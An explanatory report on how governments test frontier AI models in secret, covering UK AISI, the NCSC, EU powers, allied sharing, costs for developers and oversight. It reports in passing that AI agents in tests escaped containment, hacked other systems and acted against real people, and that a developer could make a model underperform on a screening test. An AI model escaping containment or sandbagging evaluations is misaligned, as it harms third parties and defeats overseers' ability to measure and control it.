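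The NCSC also helped after AI agents acted against real people during a hacking test, an accident the institute disclosed in August 2026. The testers had given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. Cutting off the internet would have prevented the accident but made the test less realistic. According to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. It was ready to resume most testing by October 1.

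These ties show that GCHQ staff advise the institute, but not that the institute uses classified intelligence in its tests. The institute said in 2024 that it would publish only some of its results and withhold information sensitive to national security, so its reports would probably leave out any tests based on classified intelligence.

### The Zero Energy test

On December 1, 2026, the AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a simulated network for practicing attacks). In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an earlier range, which imitated a small, weakly defended company. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the new range has stronger security controls and that its designers did not deliberately plant a way in. Many hacking exercises contain a chain of weaknesses left for the attacker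 to find, but here the models had to find unintended ones.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in every time they completed a run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs without human help. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Twelve successes are strong evidence of a high success rate. If the model's true rate were 75 percent and the runs were independent, the chance of 12 successes in a row would be:

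0.75¹² ≈ 3 percent

The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what an ordinary customer could do. Thesis9 adds that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. Real networks contain errors too, but a good security team might notice an intruder within five hours.

The NCSC, which is part of a spy agency, responded with a blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. The post told organizations to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Both the test result and the NCSC's advice on how to respond to it were therefore public.

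The British government is also fairly open about the institute's advice. A letter to Burnham from the AI Security Institute (2026), dated November 29, was on the government's website the next day.

### What the NCSC shares with companies

The NCSC's Industry 100 scheme brings company staff into the agency part-time. They get security clearances and work with its experts while their employers still pay them. Suppose Larkfield approached engineers in the AI company's London office, and one of the company's security staff spent a day a week at the NCSC. That employee could tell analysts which details would help an AI company, and the analysts would know whom to call. But the employee still could not take a secret report back to the office, and rival developers might object if only one company had staff at the NCSC.

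The Cyber League is another, looser scheme in which industry experts join NCSC analysts in workshops and discussions about threats. NCSC for Startups supports young firms that develop security products, so it would be less useful to an AI developer worried about spies.

Britain also warns likely targets openly. In November 2025 MI5, the domestic security service, told members of Parliament that Chinese intelligence was using two LinkedIn recruiter profiles to approach people. MI5 named both profiles, much as an agency could name Larkfield in a tear line.

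The NCSC also publishes longer assessments, such as *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which looks ahead to 2028. Its assessments typically combine classified intelligence with information from industry and public sources, and give the conclusions without revealing the secret sources. A small company can therefore benefit from intelligence it could never see, although it cannot check the evidence.

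The agency's shorter warnings can be more useful. On November 24, 2026, it reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Three weeks earlier, experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the number of newly discovered flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). In the November warning, the agency named Artex as the main attack software and said attackers were combining such tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. An AI company can respond by looking for accounts that resell its service.

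### Access that depends on goodwill

UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and giving it that power would require legislation, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). Companies have still shared a lot. OpenAI gave the institute models, safeguards and internal guidance on its safety policies, according to CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release.

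In September 2026, the institute temporarily lost some of this access. Anthropic and OpenAI launched new models on September 22. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British testers until American agencies finished their own reviews. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A senior US official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

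The institute regained access after 17 days. The British government said on October 12 that the institute was testing the latest models, after work with developers and the US government.

British testers could presumably have used the new models as ordinary customers during those 17 days, but they would not have had versions without safeguards. The delay would matter little for a research paper but much more for a test meant to find flaws before release, because the company might launch the model before the testers can start.

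Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to rely less on early access to models. For example, the institute could help British firms that check AI systems and develop ways to verify developers' claims. These measures would make it less vulnerable to American pressure, but they would not show ministers what an unreleased model can do.

### The European Union's powers

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. It can ask for access through the company's servers or to source code, and it can restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn. Refusing access for an evaluation can itself lead to a fine. The maximum is:

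the larger of €15 million and 3% of the company's annual worldwide turnover

A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore have to pay up to €600 million. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

The EU's treaties leave national security to its member states, and the AI Act does not cover systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes. The EU has a small intelligence center, but it depends largely on what national agencies choose to send. The Commission has procedures for handling classified documents, so French intelligence could give it a secret warning about a model if France chose to.

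Testing models for knowledge of nuclear weapons would be especially difficult. France is the only EU country with nuclear weapons, so the Commission would probably need French experts to judge whether a model's answers about weapon design were correct.

The Act also requires member states to set up "regulatory sandboxes", which are supervised trials of new products. A start-up could use one to test software that reads X-rays, with a regulator advising it on the law. If the start-up followed the regulator's guidance in good faith, it would not be fined under the Act for violations during the trial. These sandboxes are not designed to protect a frontier model's weights or a government's secret questions.

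### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report on December 4. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web.

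The companies had disclosed these incidents, so the Commission did not need an intelligence agency to learn about them. To find out what went wrong, it mainly needs the companies' records. The Commission may be able to demand these, while UK AISI would have to ask for them.

Stolen model weights would be a harder case, because the thief would keep quiet and the company might not notice. If a national spy agency found out, it could decide that telling the Commission was too risky for its source. The Commission's power to demand documents would be little use if nobody there knew about the theft.

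The Act may also not apply to tests like these. Some lawyers argue that its research exemption covers them. If they are right, the Commission could punish a company for selling a dangerous model but not for losing control of it in a test before release.

Companies also have to consider whether their secrets would be safe with the European Commission, which suffered a cyberattack that reportedly used Artex, the software in the NCSC's warning. A developer might accept a fine rather than hand over source code that foreign spies could steal, or it could offer to let officials inspect the code on its own premises.

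### Japan, Singapore, China and others

Ten other countries have set up institutes similar to UK AISI, often with British help, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Such institutes do not have to handle secrets. When several of them ran their first joint test in 2024, they used Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1, which anyone could download.

Under a law in force since May 2025, Japan's government can grant security clearances to employees of private companies and share classified information about economic security with approved firms. The law covers subjects such as critical infrastructure and supply chains. An AI developer might qualify, but the law is not evidence that any developer has received classified information.

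Singapore's AI safety institute has tested a Google model in a sealed enclave hosted in Google's cloud rather than in a government facility.

The national cyber security centers in Canada and Australia, like Britain's, are part of signals intelligence agencies. This arrangement would make it easy to give AI testers classified help, but it does not show that either country has done so.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations, including companies, and citizens to support intelligence work. Under rules from 2021, makers of network products have 48 hours to report newly discovered security flaws to the government. Since 2023, developers of chatbots that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their chatbots. The assessments mostly cover what the chatbot says, including about politics. We cannot tell from the laws how thoroughly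 officials test for dangerous abilities, or what intelligence they give the companies in return.

### What limits sharing between allies

The Five Eyes, the closest intelligence alliance, comprises the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In June 2026 it warned publicly that frontier AI could transform cyber operations within months, as Martin (2026) recounts in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Its members can agree on a public warning more easily than they can share the evidence behind it with companies.

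An agency that gives an ally a secret normally keeps control over who else sees it. If the NSA sent GCHQ its recording of the Larkfield phone call, GCHQ would need the NSA's permission to warn the AI company's London office. The NSA could instead mark the recording for Americans only, and GCHQ might never learn that British engineers were targets.

Nuclear secrets have their own rules. A 1958 treaty lets the United States and Britain exchange information about nuclear weapon design, so American officials could in principle share some of their secret test questions with British experts. Canada, Australia and New Zealand have no comparable agreement with the United States.

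U.S. export controls also vary by ally. In 2024 the United States exempted many defense exports to Britain and Australia from licensing, and Canada has a much older exemption. New Zealand has no exemption as broad. These exemptions exclude some sensitive technology, so an American tester who found that a model could help make a nerve agent would have to check the rules for each ally before sharing the finding.

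Hersman thinks a fully joint center for AI threats would be too complex and slow to negotiate. She instead proposes an American center that would work through existing links, such as the one between CAISI and UK AISI, and could later include the rest of the Five Eyes if they could deal with export controls. She also expects other countries to fall further behind the United States and Britain in what they know about these threats, partly because foreigners have limited access to frontier models.

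Even Britain's access can disappear quickly. In June, the Commerce Department banned foreign nationals from using Fable 5. As written, the ban covered UK AISI's staff, who had helped test the model's safeguards before its launch. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported that in August the US government began deciding which organizations could join Anthropic's and OpenAI's early-access programs. The White House calls participation voluntary. If the report is right, a British bank that wants early access to find its own flaws before hackers do may need US government approval.

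Allies can share test methods much more easily than intelligence. UK AISI gives away its testing software, Inspect, and several other national institutes use it. Two governments can therefore run the same test on the same model and compare scores without exchanging any intelligence.

They can also check each other's conclusions. UK AISI reports on its website that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was four months behind, at the low end of the British range. The two institutes work together, so their results are not fully independent, but the agreement still makes both results more believable.

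### Comparing the systems

| Government | Can it compel developers to cooperate? | Link to spy agencies | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Testing is voluntary, but officials have used export controls to force models off the market | Direct: the NSA decides which models are covered | Mostly results for Chinese models; the testing framework is unpublished |
| Britain | No | Close: part of GCHQ advises the testers | Detailed results for some American and Chinese models |
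| European Union | Yes, with large fines | Weak: member states choose what to share | Too early to judge |
| China | Yes | Strong: companies must support intelligence work | A list of registered services |

Companies may find Britain's openness easier to accept because UK AISI cannot punish them. When its testers find a jailbreak, OpenAI can fix it and describe the work as a success. A company that reported the same flaw to the European Commission would be giving evidence to a regulator that could fine it.

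The Commission could ask UK AISI for its test results, since the institute has more testing experience and better access to unreleased models. But if those results led to fines, companies might stop giving the institute their models, and it could not force them to continue.

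## Which developers get access, and who is left out?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google appear on nearly every list of companies that the US government briefed, tested or consulted about frontier AI in 2026. They can get warnings about spies, free testing by government experts and a chance to comment on the rules. Most other developers get public advisories.

Getting access is slow even for a rich company. Anthropic received its Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A developer that releases a model every six months would release three in that time.

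### What taking part would cost

The table compares five typical developers. A small company with simple American ownership might get through vetting faster than Anthropic did, but it would first have to find an agency willing to sponsor it.

| Developer | Clearances and secure space | Legal work | Delay to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large US lab | Has some cleared staff and can afford a secure room | Its own lawyers negotiate the terms | A month or more, which could cost it the lead in a close race |
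| Start-up without cleared staff | Needs a sponsor, then months of vetting | Outside lawyers, paid by the hour | Could use up much of its cash |
| University group | Most foreign students cannot take part, and many campuses restrict secret research | Secrecy can cost it an export control exemption | Papers may have to wait for official review |
| Open-weight developer | The same as for any company of its size | Must first find out whether it can apply | None under the framework, which reportedly excludes its models |
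| Foreign company with US customers | Needs an American subsidiary, probably with cleared American directors | Has to satisfy two governments | The US review, plus any review at home |

The review may cost large labs the most money. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on August 4 that employees would have only limited access to the model during the 30-day review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the lab would lose a month of using its best model for its own research.

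A start-up would pay less than a large lab, but the expense would strain it more. Suppose it has $12 million in the bank and spends $1 million a month. During a ten-week review, it would spend about $2.3 million, or 19 percent of its cash, before the model earned anything. If a secure room and a cleared security officer cost another $1 million a year, that would equal a month of the start-up's spending, but only 0.01 percent of revenue for a lab that takes in $10 billion a year.

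Most start-ups will probably never face the review, because their models are not capable enough. They lose more by not receiving classified threat intelligence. Larkfield could send its coding test to a start-up's engineers as easily as to a large lab's, but the start-up would have no employee cleared to receive the Secret version of the warning.

University groups rarely build frontier models, but some are good at finding weaknesses in them. American export rules exempt basic research that scientists are free to publish. A group that lets an agency restrict its publications can lose the exemption, and may then need licenses to share its work with its own foreign students. Some universities avoid the problem by doing classified research at separate sites, as MIT does at Lincoln Laboratory.

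A foreign developer's main obstacle may be trust. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that submitting a model to an American signals intelligence agency may raise national security concerns in the developer's home country. A French company, for example, would be giving its unreleased model to an agency that spies on foreign governments, including allied ones. If it refused, it might lose American banks and power companies as customers once they came to expect a government review.

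### Why leave out open-weight models?

According to Axios, the framework defines a covered model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It reportedly also states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. The White House has not explained why it excluded open models. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests two likely reasons: anyone can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, which would make a safety review "pretty toothless", and the administration wants American companies to build more open models to compete with China's.

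The argument about safeguards is weak, because the classified benchmark measures what a model can do. If the NSA finds that a model can break into power stations, that finding matters even more after someone strips out the safeguards, because they no longer protect anyone.

The competitive argument is stronger, because a review that delayed only American open models could push users toward Chinese ones. Chinese developers are unlikely to bring their models to the NSA. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). But this is a reason to make the review short, since competition does not make an American open model any safer.

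An open model with the same hacking skills as a closed one is at least as dangerous in the hands of a criminal, because the developer cannot watch for misuse or ban the user. Defenders benefit too, since a hospital can run the model on its own computers to look for flaws without asking anyone's permission. But once a developer has published the weights, it can delete only the download page, not the copies already on other people's machines. Anthropic, by contrast, switched Fable 5 off for everyone on the evening the Commerce Department acted against it in June.

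The best time to test an open model is therefore before its release, when trusted partners would also benefit most from access. An American developer could host the model on its own servers for banks and utilities to use for 30 days, then publish the weights. Administration officials told companies in August that they were considering adding open models to the framework, as Mitchell reported in *SCOOP* (2026).

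The phrase "state-of-the-art" creates another gap, because the best Chinese open models trail closed ones in hacking ability by only a few months. If the threshold rises with the best model, an open model in December could match a closed model that the NSA covered in June and still fall below the threshold. Defenders would have fixed some flaws by then, but many hospitals and small utilities would not have fixed them. A fixed threshold would avoid this problem but would cover more models every year.

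Exclusion could help open developers catch up with the leaders, because they avoid the delay. But Nolan reports that some fear customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Companies that work with open weights also do not know whether they could submit a model.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Before the dispute, the Pentagon used special versions of Claude under a contract that allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

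On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it didn't, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage military systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide its models without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the Pentagon would have little reason to compel access to Claude if it considered the model too dangerous to use. At 3:47 p.m. on the day of the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

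The Pentagon applied the label under two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts. In San Francisco on August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The government's only justification was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. The government's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing any business with Anthropic, but noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

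A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In the majority's view, the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from performing military tasks (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defense work.

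On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

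The Pentagon has a legitimate worry, since a model that refused an order in combat could get soldiers killed. But it could have bought from another company instead. The designation went much further, and Lin found that officials were still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos in sensitive areas, which is odd if they suspected the company of sabotage. Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Anthropic could afford two lawsuits, but a start-up that depended on one Pentagon contract would probably have signed.

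### How hard is it to refuse?

A clause in NSPM-11, the memorandum Trump issued in June, ends government contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that observers largely see the clause as a response to the dispute with Anthropic. The clause also covers subcontracts, so it applies to small companies that sell to the government through larger ones.

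Agency heads can grant temporary waivers for testing and threat intelligence sharing, but they must report each waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days. Breaking Defense points out that the waivers could let the NSA keep using Mythos.

The waivers make sense for security, because a contract dispute should not stop the NSA from warning a company about Larkfield. But they also let the government drop a company as a supplier while keeping access to its models for testing. The company cannot rely on getting the warnings, because an agency head can let the waiver lapse.

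The government can also apply pressure through research funding and export controls, as Campus Technology notes. Research funding matters most to universities, while export controls can reach a company with no federal contracts. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to decide which of Anthropic's customers could regain access to Mythos 5 first, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Commerce does not publish the letters imposing these controls on companies. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* warns that private orders leave the rest of the industry to guess what the danger is.

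A company deciding whether to join a voluntary scheme might compare the cost of joining with this figure:

expected cost of refusing = chance of retaliation × loss if it happens

Suppose joining would cost a large lab $20 million in delays, and the lab sees a 5 percent chance that refusing would lose it $2 billion in business. The expected cost of refusing is $100 million, so the lab joins even though it thinks retaliation is unlikely. At the same odds, a start-up with $1 million in federal sales would face an expected cost of only $50,000. The pressure to join therefore falls mainly on large companies. Small companies also have more trouble getting in.

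### Do the biggest companies write the rules?

In September, more than 25 groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish its testing framework. They argued that secrecy entrenches the largest labs, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Such entrenchment would be a form of regulatory capture.

Some evidence supports the charge. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented jointly on a draft, and the White House accepted their request about A/B testing. Officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the August briefings. A company that has not seen the rules may also not volunteer because it does not know what it would be agreeing to, a concern Semafor reported in August.

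The usual reply is that only a few companies build models dangerous enough to matter. If only three labs can build a model that breaks into power stations, testing 300 others wastes the NSA's time and burdens companies that pose little risk. The system has also hurt the largest companies, which supposedly control it. Commerce took Anthropic's best product off the market, and OpenAI postponed a launch at the government's request.

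This reply justifies limiting the tests to a few companies, but it doesn't justify keeping the rules from the rest. A start-up whose model might cross the threshold next year has to plan its staffing, security and release date now. More companies will also need testing if others keep matching the leaders' hacking skill within months. The known concession on A/B testing is minor, and outsiders can't tell whether the companies won anything larger without seeing the text.

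### Officials who join the companies

Insurance Journal reported that Elizabeth Kelly led CAISI's predecessor when it signed its first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and that she later joined Anthropic. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, sits on OpenAI's board. According to Constantin, OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA, is on Anthropic's national security advisory council.

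These people bring skills that the companies need, and none of the moves is evidence of wrongdoing. But an official who hopes to work for a lab may hesitate to embarrass it, and a former official knows whom to call when a review stalls. US law bars former officials from lobbying the government on specific cases they handled, and senior ones from lobbying their old agency for at least a year, but it generally lets them advise a new employer behind the scenes. Start-ups can rarely match the pay, so these moves tend to widen the gap between them and the large labs.

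In NSPM-11, Trump called for a reserve of outside AI experts to help agencies when needed. If it includes engineers from the large labs, they could end up judging a competitor's model, so members should at least stay out of cases involving their employers or their employers' rivals.

### When the tester is also a customer and a hacker

The NSA, whose job includes breaking into foreign computers, decides which models are covered and may examine them before release. It also uses them, and was running the latest version of Mythos in June when the export order cut off its access, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

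Suppose NSA staff test the trillion-parameter model and it finds 12 unknown flaws in a popular email server. The agency's defenders would want to tell the manufacturer about all 12, but its hackers might want to keep two secret to spy on a foreign ministry. Under rules the White House published in 2017, agencies weigh such choices together and can decide to keep a flaw secret. If they kept the two secret, the AI company would have helped to build a weapon by handing over its model for a safety test, and its customers would remain exposed to anyone else who found the same flaws.

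The agency's role as a user could also distort its judgment. If the agency relied on one company's model, it might treat that company more leniently, or it might want to delay the public release of a rival's model until it had used that model itself. There is no public evidence that the NSA has done either.

The argument for using the NSA anyway is that people who break into networks are best at judging whether a model can do the same. Britain gets some of the same expertise with less conflict of interest, because UK AISI runs the tests and GCHQ staff advise it. The NSA could reduce its own conflict by putting its testers in a separate unit and agreeing in writing to use submitted models only for testing. Ropes & Gray notes that Trump's June order calls for rules on the use of companies' intellectual property but leaves the details to negotiation. A company could insist that the NSA report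 every flaw found during a test to the software's maker.

### Opening the door wider

Publishing the entry criteria would be the easiest improvement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in September, people in the industry still did not know how to approach the government, who would review their models or what counted as covered. One of them summed up the official definition as "you know what I mean". The government could publish an unclassified screening test of, say, 100 hacking tasks. Any developer could run it, including one in Paris or at a university, and only those whose models scored above 40 would need to ask for the classified benchmark. A dishonest company could make its model do badly on purpose, so officials would need to spot-check low scores.

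Shared secure rooms would lower each company's fixed cost. If a room and its guards cost $1 million a year and 20 companies split that equally, each would pay $50,000. The companies would have to book separate times, and their staff would still need clearances.

Agencies could address the longest wait, which is for clearances, by sponsoring one or two people early at each company whose model came close to the threshold. Those people would then be ready when the next model crossed it. Agencies should follow fixed criteria when choosing whom to sponsor, so that they don't grant clearances as favors or withhold them from critics.

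Making a civilian agency the first point of contact would give every developer one public place to start. According to Nolan, Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, argues that oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". CAISI could run the screening test, answer questions from companies without cleared staff and send only the most capable models to the NSA, so a foreign developer with a weaker model would never have to deal with a spy agency.

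CAISI would need far more than its $10 million a year to do this. It is also part of the Commerce Department, which sent Anthropic the export control letter in June, so a developer that used the civilian route would still be giving its test results to a department that could force its model off the market.

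## How can secret testing be held to account?

Whichever agency tests a model, outsiders need a way to tell whether it did the work competently and treated the developer fairly. Secrecy makes that harder, but some secrecy is necessary.

### Why keep a test secret?

Campus Technology notes that detailed hacking tests could help attackers evaluate and improve their own systems. A test question about weapons can reveal even more. If it relies on a fact from an informant in a foreign laboratory, the laboratory's security officers could use the question to identify the informant.

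Publishing the test questions would spoil them for later tests once they ended up in training data. Secrecy may also make companies more candid. Developers give CAISI access to versions of their models that lack safeguards, and they might stop if every embarrassing result were published.

These are good reasons to hide the questions and answers, but not the rules. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but sees "no good reason to hide how the program works." Defenders of the secrecy told Mitchell that the framework was still evolving. But agencies often publish draft rules and revise them later, and a company that had planned around an old version would need to know about the change.

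Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, compares AI testing with bank regulation, where outside auditors know what counts as a violation. American bank examiners keep each bank's overall rating confidential, but they work under published rules.

### What could officials publish?

| Information | Does the case for secrecy apply? | What officials could publish |
|---|---|---|
| That a test took place | Hardly, once the model is on sale; before then, it could reveal a company's plans | The model's name and the test dates, on release day |
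| Who ran it | Only to individual testers, whom spies might approach | The agency and its contractors |
| Method | To the questions, the answers and any intelligence behind them | The number of tasks and tries, the tools allowed, whether safeguards were on |
| Pass mark | Partly, because a developer could aim just below it | The mark, or at least who sets it and when it last changed |
| Result | To details that would help an attacker, until someone fixes the flaws | Whether the model passed the threshold, and an overall score |
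| Action taken | Rarely, since the developer and its customers will notice | Any delay, restriction or requested change, with a general reason |

The pass mark is the hardest of these to judge. A developer that knows the mark is 60 and that its model scored 63 has a reason to make the model slightly worse at hacking. But if it does not know which tasks are on the test, it would have to weaken the model's hacking skills in general, and customers who use the model to find flaws in their own systems would notice.

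Even a one-line result would help a hospital that was choosing between two models.

The response to OpenAI's July accident shows how much detail can safely be published. About six weeks after its models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI published a 37-page report. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) recounts that two independent research groups published their own analysis the same day, based on about 1,300 records of what the AI agents had done. Outside researchers could then start working on defenses but could not find out whether the government's framework tests for this kind of escape.

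### Nine questions from five senators

On August 3, 2026, Democratic senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly wrote to six senior officials about restrictions on AI models. Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), contained nine questions. The senators asked:

- what process and standards officials use to decide that a model is dangerous enough to restrict
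- which laws allow the restrictions, and whether officials will use export controls against foreign nationals inside the United States
- which agencies and officials decide
- whether independent experts can take part in the benchmarking
- how a company can present evidence, fix a problem or appeal
- how officials tell a narrow jailbreak from an unacceptable danger, and whether they treat similar models alike
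- how officials record the changes they ask a company to make to a model, including informal requests
- how they will avoid cutting off customers, allies and foreign employees who pose no risk
- whether the restrictions so far could push customers toward Chinese models.

The question about informal requests may be the most useful for accountability. If an official asks a company by phone to delay a model, there may be no order to challenge in court and no document for an inspector to find. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 in June after discussions with the administration, and outsiders still do not know exactly what officials asked for.

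The senators asked for an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary, within 30 days of receipt, which put the deadline in early September. The administration does not appear to have published an answer, though it may have replied privately. The senators did not write to the director of the NSA, who decides which models are covered.

Other lawmakers kept asking questions, including two Democratic senators who asked on October 6 how much influence the industry had over the framework (Gold, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, 2026). Some Republicans also want more oversight. In August, Senator Jim Banks asked the Treasury secretary about federal oversight of unreleased models (Office of Senator Banks, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026). In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, called for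 federal safety standards and independent testing, including tests of whether models try to escape (CyberScoop, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, 2026).

### What NSPM-11 leaves out

The Biden administration published NSM-25 with a separate framework on civil liberties, which banned some uses of AI, identified others that needed extra scrutiny and set minimum safeguards for agencies. NSPM-11, Trump's replacement for NSM-25, has no such framework, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). EPIC argues that NSPM-11 tells agencies to respect constitutional rights but gives them little guidance on how to do so.

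EPIC also objects to a passage in the memorandum that refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because the law also protects many noncitizens in the United States. The wording matters for the partnerships with AI companies because these may include help with vetting staff. If the French engineer who ran Larkfield's coding test were a permanent resident, an agency that read the memorandum narrowly might take less care with the engineer's personal records than with an American colleague's. The memorandum cannot repeal the laws that protect permanent residents, so the wording may change little in practice. But if an agency did mishandle those records in a classified program, the engineer would probably never find out.

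### Congress

By law, the president must keep the congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. Committee members can read about a secret benchmark and question the NSA director in private. But officials could argue that testing an American company's product is not an intelligence activity, and the law does not settle the point.

It is a bad sign that Warner, the Senate committee's vice chair, had to ask such basic questions in a public letter. Gillibrand, who led the effort, is also on the committee (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). They may have known some of the answers and wanted them made public, but that would show a different weakness, because members generally cannot repeat what they learn in secret.

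In March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least "not wittingly". Wyden knew this was wrong but could not say why in public. Most Americans learned the truth three months later, when Edward Snowden leaked the evidence. Senator Warner's remark that Mythos had broken into almost all classified systems shows the opposite problem, because he described a secret result that the public had no way to check.

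Lawmakers also have trouble judging the technology for themselves. McDaniel (2026) reports in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* that Senate offices can use chatbots such as ChatGPT but not the more advanced tools at the center of the debate.

The administration can easily ignore a letter from senators in the minority. From January 2027, Democrats will chair the committees in both houses and will be able to issue subpoenas. The White House could still resist the subpoenas, and a court fight over secret documents might outlast several generations of models.

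### Inspectors general and auditors

Each large agency has an inspector general who investigates waste and misconduct. Inspectors general can have staff with clearances, and they often publish unclassified versions of classified reports. An inspector general could check whether the NSA applied the same threshold to every developer, or whether its hackers used a model that a company had submitted only for testing. Inspectors at DHS did similar work when they found that officials there could not measure the value of the classified indicators the department shared.

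Limited independence weakens oversight by inspectors general. The defense secretary can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from auditing intelligence matters to protect national security, though Congress must be told. In January 2025, Trump fired about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A judge later ruled the firings unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

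The Government Accountability Office works for Congress, so the president cannot fire its auditors. It could examine CAISI's budget and testing procedures without much difficulty. But it has much less power over spy agencies, and it cannot sue for records about activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence.

### Courts

In August, Judge Rita Lin called the government's actions against Anthropic "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). She could reach that conclusion because Anthropic sued and the government had to explain itself. A dispute over a secret test might never reach a court. A developer whose model the NSA designates unfairly may not see the evidence. Even if it does, it may prefer, as Anthropic did over Fable 5, to negotiate with officials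 who can delay its next product rather than sue them.

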